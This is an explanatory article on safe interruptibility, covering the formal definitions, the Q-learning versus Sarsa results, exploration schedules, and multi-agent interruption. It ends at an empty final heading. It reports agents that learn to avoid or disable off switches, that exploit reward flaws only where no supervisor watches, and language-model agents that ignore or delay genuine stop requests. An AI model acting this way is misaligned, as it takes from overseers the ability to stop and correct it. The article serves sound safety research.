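# Safe interruptibility as a comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted runs

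## What an interruption is and which runs are compared

An AI agent is safely interruptible if people can stop or override it, and if neither the interruptions nor the expectation of them changes what it otherwise does or learns. The term dates from 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied agents that learn by trial and error under human supervision. The human sometimes has to press a red button to stop a harmful action. If the agent expected a reward from that action, it may eventually learn to avoid being stopped, for example by disabling the button.

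Safe interruptibility is one part of a broader idea called corrigibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a corrigible agent as one that helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it. Interruptibility covers the everyday part of this, when operators intervene in what the agent is doing. A safely interruptible agent tries neither to prevent nor to cause these interventions.

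Whether interruptions changed an agent's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done without them. The definition therefore compares runs, which makes it what computer scientists call a hyperproperty. The best-known hyperproperty, noninterference, comes from computer security.

### Agents, rewards and runs

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its environment is everything outside it, including people. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states of the environment to actions. Orseau and Armstrong's definition lets the choice depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, and lets the policy assign probabilities to several actions instead of choosing one.

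A run (also called a trace, history or trajectory) is the step-by-step record of what an agent observed and did during one execution. The observations and actions depend on each other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot's actions influence the observations it receives at the next cycle. One forced action early in a run can therefore alter everything after it.

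Most of the definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which the agent also receives a number at each step, the reward. The designers choose the rule that produces this number, and in doing so they set the task. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most over time. Since a run may have no end, later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks them step by step, and the value of a policy is the average, over everything that chance can do, of

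r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward of 0.6 at every step has a value of 6.

An interrupt signal is an input that an authorised person or system uses to stop, pause or override the agent. Orseau and Armstrong mention a remote control, a digitally signed message and an automatic detector that detects when a robot is at the edge of a cliff. During the interruption, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from the edge. When the interruption ends, it returns to its ordinary rule, called the base policy.

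The word "authorised" matters because an agent may also encounter stop requests that no operator sent. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) planted such a request in files and query results that language-model agents read during their work, 32 times for each model. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of the 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. But when the models had no way to check the sender, Qwen also failed to comply with genuine stop requests in 47.5% of tests on command-line tasks, and Fable in 23.0%. With a signature check available, the rates were 11.7% and zero.

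### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong's example is a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is the more important job, so the designers give it a reward of 1 and sorting a reward of 0.6. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, a human quickly shuts it down and carries it inside, and the robot gets no reward for that trip.

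Treat each round of work as a choice between one outing and one spell of sorting. Without the human, an outing earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6, so the robot should always go out. With the human, an outing earns on average

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

which is less than 0.6. A robot that keeps a running average of what each choice has brought in will settle on these figures after enough outings, and from then on it will stay inside. With γ = 0.9 and one step per round, always going out has a value of 10 without the shutdowns and 5 with them. Always sorting has a value of 6 either way. (Orseau and Armstrong also draw the walk outside as a separate step with reward 0. The sums here fold it into the outing. If it counted as a full step and the robot came back in with each box, a dry outing would average only 0.5 per step and sorting would win even without rain.)

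The task is the same, since the reward for carrying a box is still 1 and the designers still want the boxes carried. But the experience the robot learns from has changed, and in it a shutdown is indistinguishable from any other bad result of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot treating the human's interventions as part of the task, when they ought to be external to it. They warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

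Interruptions can also distort the robot's estimates before they change its behavior. If a share p of outings ends in a shutdown, an outing earns 1 − p on average, so sorting earns more once p is above 0.4. At p = 0.3 the robot still goes outside every time, as it would have without interruptions, but its estimate for an outing has fallen from 1 to 0.7. If the designers later raise the reward for sorting to 0.8, this robot will stay in, while one that was never interrupted would still go out.

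An agent can also learn to seek interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a version of the problem in which shutdown means a total reward of 0. An agent that expects a positive total then gains by preventing its shutdown, and one that expects a negative total gains by causing it. Only an agent that expects exactly 0 is indifferent. This is why the paper's goal is agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

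### Stopping when told, and staying undistorted

The warehouse robot always stops without resisting when the human shuts it down, but something has still gone wrong. To explain the problem, we need to separate two demands.

One demand is that the agent stops when told. We can check this in a single run, without comparing it to another run, by finding the stop signal in the record and looking at what the agent did next. Biyani and colleagues tested this by inserting a stop request partway through recorded work sessions and classifying the responses of seven current models. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions per task, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. In one failure, Kimi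 K3 checked the signature and found it valid, but put off stopping because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

The ShutdownMod tests use a different kind of switch from the one in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017). This is why these results seem at odds with that paper's remark that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". In the 2017 model, the switch acts on the agent from outside. While someone holds the button down, the interruption policy replaces the agent's own choices, and designers can add such a layer to any policy. In the ShutdownMod tests, the request arrives as text, and whether the agent stops depends on its own next response. For El Mhamdi and colleagues, the real difficulty is training an agent that does not learn to avoid being switched off.

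That difficulty belongs to the other requirement, that interruption should not change the rest of the agent's behaviour. The record of a single day might show the robot sorting boxes from morning to evening and doing nothing wrong. Sorting may have been the best use of the day, or a month of shutdowns may have taught the robot to keep away from the door. Telling which is true requires knowing what the same robot would have done that day without the earlier shutdowns.

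Neither demand implies the other. The warehouse robot meets the first and fails the second. A robot with a disconnected button fails the first because nobody can stop it. It still meets the second, since it behaves identically whether or not anyone presses the button and so passes any comparison between the two cases.

Official texts focus on stopping. The European Union's AI Act requires that operators be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) criticises this phrase for not specifying who may press the button and when. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

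A fuller definition comes from the international consensus on AI safety that Singapore convened in 2026. Interruptibility there means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The accompanying advice to developers is to build these mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, as system-level privileges. Defining interruptibility by what operators can do is useful for engineering because a team can test each of these powers on the system it has built. The definition also covers reversing an agent's actions, which has no counterpart in Orseau and Armstrong's definition.

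Still, the warehouse robot could satisfy every clause and avoid being interrupted. Even if its operators can pause it, redirect it and undo its work, and all of these controls are beyond its reach, it can stay indoors sorting boxes so that no one has a reason to pause it. The ban on tampering comes closest to catching this problem, because it restricts what the agent may do before any signal arrives, but staying indoors isn't tampering.

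### Three comparisons

"With and without interruptions" can refer to three pairs of runs, depending on when the interruption happens. In each case, the most direct test uses paired runs, which start from the same point and differ only in the interruption or in some hint of it.

The earliest point at which behaviour can diverge is before any signal. Neither run contains an actual interruption, but the prospect of one differs between them. An interruption cue is information the agent receives that an interruption is possible or likely. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), where Armstrong worked, gave the example of an automated delivery vehicle that should not learn to behave differently when watched. In the warehouse, two mornings might have the same stock and weather, but on one of them an operator stands at the door with the remote control and never uses it. If the robot carries boxes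 on one morning and sorts them on the other, the prospect of interruption alone caused the difference. This can happen without any learning. A language-model agent might read in its instructions that someone may shut it down at five o'clock, and skip its checks to finish by then.

The next question is whether the robot, once released, behaves as it would have if nobody had shut it down. By then the human has carried it inside, the rain has stopped, and it is running under its base policy again. The two runs cannot match step for step, because in one the robot is indoors and in the other it is outside with a box, so somebody has to decide which features of the runs should agree.

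Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, ran a similar comparison on language-model agents. An agent first carries out a task on a website from the user's opening request. The experimenters then replay that run, by default to 60% of its length, insert a further message from the user, and let the agent continue. Each of the 165 tasks yields an interrupted run and a matched uninterrupted one. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in both runs on 21 tasks, only in the interrupted run on 70, only in the uninterrupted run on 1, and in neither on 73. Zou and colleagues scored both runs against the user's final wishes, but the uninterrupted agent never received the message that completed them, so the 70 tasks are not a sign of distortion. A test of safe interruptibility would keep the paired runs but replace the message with a pause that tells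 the agent nothing new about its task, so any change in the outcome would need another explanation.

The remaining comparison is between what the agent learns from a history with interruptions and what it would have learned from one without them. The warehouse robot fails this comparison. The Future of Humanity Institute's other example was a Mars rover training on Earth. Whenever the rover strays out of bounds, engineers shut it down, return it to its starting place and turn it on again. There may be nobody to do that on Mars, so a rover that had learned to rely on being returned would have learned the wrong behavior.

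An agent can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Suppose the designers freeze the warehouse robot's policy once it has learned to stay in. The robot now sorts boxes whether or not an operator stands at the door, and it resumes sorting after any pause, so it passes the tests of behaviour before a signal and after release. Only what it learned is distorted. Conversely, the language-model agent that rushes to beat a five o'clock shutdown fails the test of behaviour before a signal, though it may never have been interrupted in training.

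For learning agents, descriptions of safe interruptibility also differ on whether expected value or behaviour should stay the same. El Mhamdi and colleagues summarise the 2016 idea as requiring the learned policy to have the same expected value whether or not training allowed interruptions. MIRI says the agent should act as though people will never interrupt it again, however often they have in the past. By MIRI's description, the warehouse robot should go back out for the boxes, even though someone will carry it in again on half of its outings.

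## Comparing the value of what is learned

Orseau and Armstrong's own definition is closer to MIRI's description than to the summary by El Mhamdi and colleagues. It compares the reward that an interrupted agent would earn from now on if people stopped interrupting it for good with the reward that the best possible policy would earn from the same position. The agent is safely interruptible if the difference shrinks to zero as it learns. The comparison does not involve an agent that was never interrupted.

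### Interruptions as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong treat interruptions as temporary changes in the agent's own policy so that they don't look like part of the task. During an interruption, the warehouse robot still acts and records what it does, but a different rule picks its actions. Its records then look as if it had chosen to go back inside.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might be 1 when an interrupt signal has arrived and 0 the rest of the time.
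- The bound θₜ (theta), also between 0 and 1, limits how likely an interruption can be at step t. The agent switches to the interruption policy with probability θₜ × I, drawn afresh at every step.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ picks the actions during the interruption.

An operator called INT combines these with the base policy π. If π(a | h) is the probability that π chooses action a after history h, then

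INT(π)(a | h) = θₜI(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) · π(a | h)

Suppose someone has pressed the button, so I = 1, and θₜ is 0.9. The base policy would walk outside with probability 0.8 and the interruption policy never would. The robot then walks outside with probability 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

θ and I belong to the agent, and together they give the probability that it switches policy once somebody has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong warn against misreading θ as the rate at which people press the button. At θ = 0.9, the button fails one time in ten. The designers make it unreliable on purpose, for a reason related to exploration.

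Which action is recorded also matters a great deal. Suppose the robot was about to carry on towards a box when the human overrode it and sent it inside. Recording "went inside, reward 0" teaches the robot something true about going inside, but recording "carried on, reward 0" teaches it that carrying on is bad, which brings back the original problem. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built their analysis around this distinction, separating the virtual policy, which the agent has learned, from the empirical policy, which describes the actions that actually happen.

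### What the definition compares

The value V(h, π′) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π′ after history h. Orseau and Armstrong call this the extension value when a different policy produced h.

In their definition, the history hₜ is the record of the agent as it really ran, interruptions included, so INT(π) produced it. There are two ways of continuing from there, both free of interruptions. One follows π*, the best policy for the environment. The other follows the agent's base policy π, which may go on learning. The difference in value is

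gap(t) = V(hₜ, π*) − V(hₜ, π)

If the gap tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of some chosen class, π is a strongly asymptotically optimal extension of INT(π). If only the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to 0, the extension is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced both standards for learning agents in general. An agent that meets only the weak standard can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up tends to 0.

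Under their Definition 6, a base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θₜ rising to 1 for which π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT(π). The definition has a strong and a weak version, depending on the kind of extension.

The warehouse robot that has learned to stay in fails this test. Always going out without shutdowns is worth 10 and always sorting is worth 6, so the gap is about 4. The gap remains as long as the rainy-day shutdowns give the robot a reason to sort.

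Both continuations start from the same history because an agent may be unable to undo the effects of earlier events. A robot that people have interrupted for a year might be in a different place from one they left alone, with different stock and different damage. Comparing the two robots' rewards would mix the effects of what each has learned with the effects of its circumstances.

Some agents fail this test even though interruptions have no effect on them. One example is a robot that follows a fixed rule to sort boxes whatever happens. The definition covers every initiation function, including one that always returns 0, and in that case the requirement reduces to ordinary asymptotic optimality. The robot fails because its fixed rule is not asymptotically optimal. The definition therefore requires both indifference to interruptions and competence at the task. El Mhamdi and colleagues object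 that agents learning side by side often have no guarantee of reaching optimal behaviour. Their own version drops optimality and requires instead that the learning updates not depend on interruptions.

An agent can also pass even if interruptions have changed its behaviour. If two routes to the boxes earn the same reward and one is out of the operator's sight, a robot that takes the hidden route because of past shutdowns loses no value. The requirement also sets no deadline, because it only concerns the limit. The robot could stay indoors for ten years and still pass, provided it eventually learned to go out.

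### The policy that earns the most

Orseau and Armstrong use a small environment to show that the most rewarding policy under interruption can be unsafe. The environment has two states, s₁ and s₂, two actions, a and b, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and takes it to s₂. In s₂, action a also earns 1. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b, which earns 0 there.

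Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the same policy, starting in s₁, is worth less than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The first term is the reward for leaving s₁. The second is the discounted reward in s₂, where the agent gets 1 at most half the time. The third assumes a reward of 1 at every later step, as if nobody interrupted the agent again, so the true figure is lower. Always taking b in s₁ is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

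So once people interrupt the agent often enough, it earns more by staying out of s₂. Orseau and Armstrong call the policy that does best under interruption "int-optimal", and it does not meet their definition. At every step of every history it produces from s₁, the optimal uninterrupted policy is worth 2 and the int-optimal policy is worth 1.8. The gap stays at 0.2, so neither the gap nor its average goes to zero. The policy of always taking a meets the definition trivially, because it is the optimal uninterrupted policy and its gap is always 0, even though it earns less than 1.75 while the interruptions last.

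Designers who adopt this definition are choosing to give up reward. They want the agent that keeps walking into s₂ and keeps getting stopped.

Yudkowsky (2017) objects in *Interruptibility* that the approach only changes what happens after an actual interruption, so it would not help with an AI that foresees being shut off before it has ever been interrupted. This seems wrong as a criticism of the definition, because in the example the definition rules out an agent that takes b from the start, even though nobody ever interrupts it. The objection is stronger against learning rules, which can stop an agent from drawing the wrong lesson from past interruptions but do nothing about an agent that works out the consequences of future ones.

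### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Designers who don't know the optimal policy need a learning algorithm that reaches it even when people interrupt the agent. Orseau and Armstrong first study this problem in Markov decision processes, environments where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Both algorithms they compare keep a table whose entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random.

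After each step, the agent knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r and the new state s′. It then moves one entry part of the way towards a fresh estimate, by a fraction α called the learning rate. In Q-learning the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa, short for state-action-reward-state-action, uses

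Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, which is INT(π) under interruption.

In the two-state environment, an interruption in s₂ makes a Q-learning agent take b and receive nothing. The agent correctly updates the entry for b in s₂, because b earns nothing there, and leaves the entry for a unchanged. When it next updates its estimate of leaving s₁, it uses the larger of the two entries for s₂. Its estimates for s₁ settle at 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so its base policy keeps choosing a.

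A Sarsa agent updates its estimate of leaving s₁ using the value of the next action taken, which is nearly always the forced b as θ approaches 1. Taking b in s₂ earns 0 and then at most 1.8, discounted by 0.5, so it is worth at most 0.9. Leaving s₁ is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, while staying is worth 1.8, so the agent learns to stay out of s₂.

The general proof works by averaging each update over chance. For Q-learning, the average target for an entry is

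r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states. If you compute these targets from two different tables, the largest difference between the tables shrinks by at least a factor of γ. It follows that exactly one table reproduces itself, and the agent's estimates converge to it if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α falls at a suitable rate. None of θ, I and πᴵᴺᵀ appears in the formula. Interruptions affect how often the agent updates each entry, but every entry ends up at the same value.

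For Sarsa under interruption, the corresponding target tends to

r(s, a) + γ · E[θI(s′) · (average of Q(s′, a′) under πᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θI(s′)) · max Q(s′, a′)]

This also shrinks differences, so Sarsa converges reliably too. But the formula includes all three parts of the interruption scheme, and they change the table Sarsa converges to.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. In their variant, Safe-Sarsa, the a′ in the update is a fresh sample from the base policy in s′, whether or not the agent goes on to take that action. During an interruption, the agent therefore learns as if it were about to follow the base policy, even if it takes a different action. The target no longer depends on θ, so Safe-Sarsa converges to the same table as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt prove the same for an equivalent rule, Virtual Sarsa. They also extend both results from interruptions to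 any change that a supervisor or a fault makes to the agent's actions, including changes that depend on its whole policy.

Deleting the interrupted episodes is a more obvious repair, but it can leave the agent's estimates biased. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a counterexample. An agent chooses between action b, worth γ/2, and action a, which leads to a state where chance decides between a good ending, worth 2/3, and a worse one. That state is worth 1/3 on average, so action a is worth γ/3 and b is the better choice. If the worse ending always triggers an interruption and the designers delete those episodes, action a leads to the good ending in every remaining episode. Its estimated value rises to 2γ/3, so the agent switches to it and is interrupted more often than before. Safe-Sarsa avoids this because it discards no experience.

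### Policy search

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all learning algorithms can be fixed this easily, and named policy search as a doubtful case. Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly and may not keep a table of values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists one such method, policy gradient, alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible, and attributes this to on-policy learning.

Langlois and Everitt show that the on-policy/off-policy split doesn't predict which algorithms adapt to interruptions. Virtual Sarsa, for example, is on-policy but doesn't adapt to them. Whether an algorithm adapts depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. Black-box policy search, which includes evolution strategies, evaluates each candidate policy only by the reward it collects in practice. If the search succeeds, it finds the policy that collects the most reward with the interruptions in place,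 which in the two-state environment is the policy that avoids s₂. So this kind of policy search is not safely interruptible as it stands, though a modification might make it so.

Their experiments matched the theory's predictions. In one test, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore harmful ones. The experimenters could have made Q-learning avoid the whisky by recording the action it chose instead of the random one that replaced it, but someone has to decide in advance which changes the agent should learn from.

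A third environment had a flaw in its reward. The agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and either way it could do the task honestly or exploit the flaw. Doing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, and the agent received a reward of −3.

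Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, where no supervisor stepped in. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable, since they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That seems right, but these agents still try to exploit the flaw, so ignoring interruptions does not improve an agent's aims.

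### Why the button has to fail sometimes

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Suppose an operator interrupts the robot every time it reaches the door, and the interruption always works (θ = 1). The robot will only ever follow the interruption policy there, so it cannot learn what lies beyond the door. θ therefore has to stay below 1 during learning, but it also has to rise toward 1 because people want interruptions to work reliably.

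Orseau and Armstrong work out how fast θ, the probability that a press interrupts the robot, can rise. Suppose the robot has visited a state n times and has m actions to choose from. It can try a particular action despite a press only if the interruption fails, which has probability 1 − θ, and the base policy then explores and picks that action, which has probability at least ε/m. If 1 − θ and ε both fall in proportion to 1/√n, their product falls in proportion to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot will try the action infinitely often. If both fell as 1/n, their product would fall as 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the robot would eventually stop trying the action. Alternatively, 1 − θ and ε can fall as 1/log t, where t is the time step, regardless of the number of visits.

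With θ = 1 − 1/√n, the button still fails once in 100 presses after 10,000 visits to a state. A smaller constant, as in θ = 1 − 0.01/√n, starts θ at 0.99 and keeps the guarantee, but the agent explores only a hundredth as much in the states where people keep pressing. Even then, a button that fails at random is a poor safeguard for a robot near a cliff. There is a conflict here between making the agent stop when told and preventing interruptions from distorting what it learns. Designers could avoid this conflict by training the agent without interruptions and adding the button afterwards, since the optimal policy is safely interruptible for any θ. Orseau and Armstrong also want the agent to be safely interruptible while it learns, because an agent in a changing environment never finishes learning.

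They leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the convergence guarantees. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the slow schedules are designed for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster rise may be enough in practice. Åslund (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proves that θ = 1 − c/n, for a constant c between 0 and 1, gives enough exploration if the base policy never settles on probability 0 or 1 for any action. With c = 1/2, the failure rate after 10,000 visits is one in 20,000. But an agent that never stops taking inferior actions at random also never closes the gap in Orseau and Armstrong's definition, so the button becomes more reliable at the expense of a permanent loss of value.

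There may be no suitable schedule for other kinds of interference. Langlois and Everitt note that when a supervisor can change actions in arbitrary ways, exploring at random with probability ε does not guarantee that the agent will ever see the result of every action.

### A universal agent

Tables work only if states recur. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a chatbot never returns to the same state as its conversation with a person progresses. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also ask whether safe interruptibility is possible in a far larger class, all deterministic computable environments. These are environments that a computer program could reproduce exactly and in which the same actions always have the same results.

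Orseau and Armstrong start from an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter. It goes through a fixed list of all the programs that might describe its world, finds the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the optimal policy for that program. It occasionally explores by taking random actions for log t steps in a row. AIXI, the best-known universal agent, plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. It is not a good candidate because, without extra exploration, it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

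In the original agent, an exploration burst starts at time t with probability 1/t. With interruptions, this would force θ to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability to roughly 1/√t, so θ can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is about 0.93 after a million steps. They also keep the agent from changing its plan between bursts, to simplify the proof. They prove that the agent with these changes is weakly safely interruptible.

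The agent only moves forward through its list of programs and never passes the true one, so it eventually settles on some program. Suppose it settles on a wrong one whose plan keeps losing reward. Then there is always a short sequence of actions that would expose the error. Because the bursts keep getting longer, some will by luck run through such a sequence without interruption. The chance of this shrinks over time, but slowly enough that it happens infinitely often, so the agent would have discarded the program, which contradicts the assumption that it settled on it. The bursts take up a share of the agent's time that shrinks to 0, so the average gap also goes to 0.

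This agent plans ahead, which answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. It chooses each plan as though it would carry out every step itself, so the prospect of an interruption does not affect its choice. However, it cannot be built, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. They also proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues avoided this second limit with an agent that explores at random, more often when it expects to learn more. Its value converges to the optimum in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided that it does not keep becoming more farsighted. To make this agent strongly safely interruptible, one would also have to prove that it still explores enough when it is interrupted.

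### What the agent cannot undo or does not see

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. This assumption fails for a robot that can fall down a lift shaft. The definition doesn't need the assumption, because both continuations start from the agent's actual history, but this means an agent can pass even after irreversible damage. Lattimore and Hutter observed that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. Similarly, if a shutdown leaves the warehouse robot permanently in a ditch, both continuations are worth 0 and the robot passes. An exploring robot that permanently breaks its own off switch can also pass, as long as it carries boxes properly afterwards.

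Such accidents are not rare for agents that explore enough. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, unless the world offers near-maximal reward forever, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They count the second outcome as incapacitation. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, including whatever destroys it. They propose instead an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor in the long run.

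The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume that the agent sees the full state, so it needs no memory of how it got there. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones with incomplete information about other aircraft. The drones' policies rely on an internal memory, which keeps updating during an override on the results of manoeuvres that someone else chose. After regaining control, drones with a standard memory collided more often, and their altered actions fed back into the memory and prolonged the problem. The policies had already finished training, so the extra collisions came from the state of their memory, not from anything they had learned about interruptions. Conrad and colleagues redesigned the memory to take account of when an override was under way. Their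 best version cut collisions after interruptions by 74% and performed no worse without interruptions.

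## Requiring learning not to depend on interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's definition also assumes that the agent learns alone. When several agents learn at the same time, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed their condition on learning updates for this case and call it dynamic safe interruptibility.

### Adam and Bob

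Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow, endless road. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which cannot overtake. Each car gets a reward for driving fast and a penalty for getting too close to the vehicle in front. Without interruptions, both cars learn to drive fast and keep their distance.

Adam often takes over his car and brakes, which slows both cars down. Bob never touches his controls. But when Bob's car is right behind him, Adam doesn't dare to brake. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that Bob's car earns 1 for a step at full speed and 0.2 for a step behind a braking car, and that following too closely costs 0.1. If Adam brakes on 30% of the steps when he has room to, keeping a safe distance earns Bob's car

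0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

per step, while tailgating earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Bob's car learns to tailgate, although keeping its distance would earn 1 if Adam never braked. Then it snows, and Adam has a good reason to brake. His controls work perfectly, but he is afraid to use them.

Orseau and Armstrong's approach treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. It does not apply to Bob's car, because nobody ever interrupts that car and Adam's braking is, for it, just an event on the road ahead. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent would not solve the problem. They add that a malicious Adam could use his brake to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

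### A condition on each update

In their model, every agent keeps a table of estimated values, as in Q-learning, and all agents act at once. The combination of their actions at one step is the joint action. Their Definition 2 has two conditions, which must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

- There is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 with which the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
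- Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible next table is the same whatever θ is.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | all tables at t, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | all tables at t, sₜ, aₜ)

for every agent and every table Q. Setting θ to 0 gives agents that never respond to interruptions. The condition therefore compares an interrupted learner with an uninterrupted one, which Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not do. But it only compares them over a single update, starting from the same tables, state and action.

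This requirement implies that if further updates leave a table unchanged on average for one value of θ, they do so for every value. Interruptions therefore cannot create a resting point for learning that would not exist without them.

Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's definition, this one doesn't require the robot to be competent. A robot that occasionally explores but never changes its table meets both conditions, because it does no learning that interruptions could distort.

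The exploration condition is harder to meet with more agents. To guarantee that the agents try a particular joint action, El Mhamdi and colleagues count only the steps on which all of them explore and none responds to an interruption. If the exploration rate and 1 − θ both fall as 1/log t, the probability of such a step falls as 1/(log t)²ᵐ for m agents. The sum of these probabilities over all steps still grows without limit, because any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t, so the guarantee still holds. But with more agents, it is less likely that all of them will obey when their buttons are pressed at once. With θ = 1 − 1/log t, each agent obeys a press with probability 93% after a million steps, so the chance that ten agents all obey is about 47%.

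### Agents that see each other's actions

A neutral learning rule, as El Mhamdi and colleagues define it, automatically satisfies the condition on updates. Such a rule must not use θ, and given the state, the joint action and the tables, the experience the agent learns from must not depend on θ. Q-learning is neutral because it learns from the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the environment alone determines the last two. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa is also neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because its experience includes the next action, which may have been set by an interruption.

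A neutral rule is enough if every agent observes the joint action and keeps a separate entry for each joint action. Bob's car then has one entry for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on, and another for doing so while Adam's car brakes. Adam's interruptions affect how often Bob's car updates each entry, but not what it learns from any one update, since the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the joint action.

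This solves only part of the problem, because Bob's car still has to choose an action without knowing what Adam's car is about to do. If it predicts that action from past behaviour, it will predict braking, and the interruptions will influence its choice even though they don't affect its table. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise this and say that the definition should then cover any quantity the policy depends on, not just the table. The tables also become huge. With ten agents and five actions each, a table has 5¹⁰ entries per state, almost ten million, compared with five for an agent that tracks only its own actions.

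### Agents that see only their own actions

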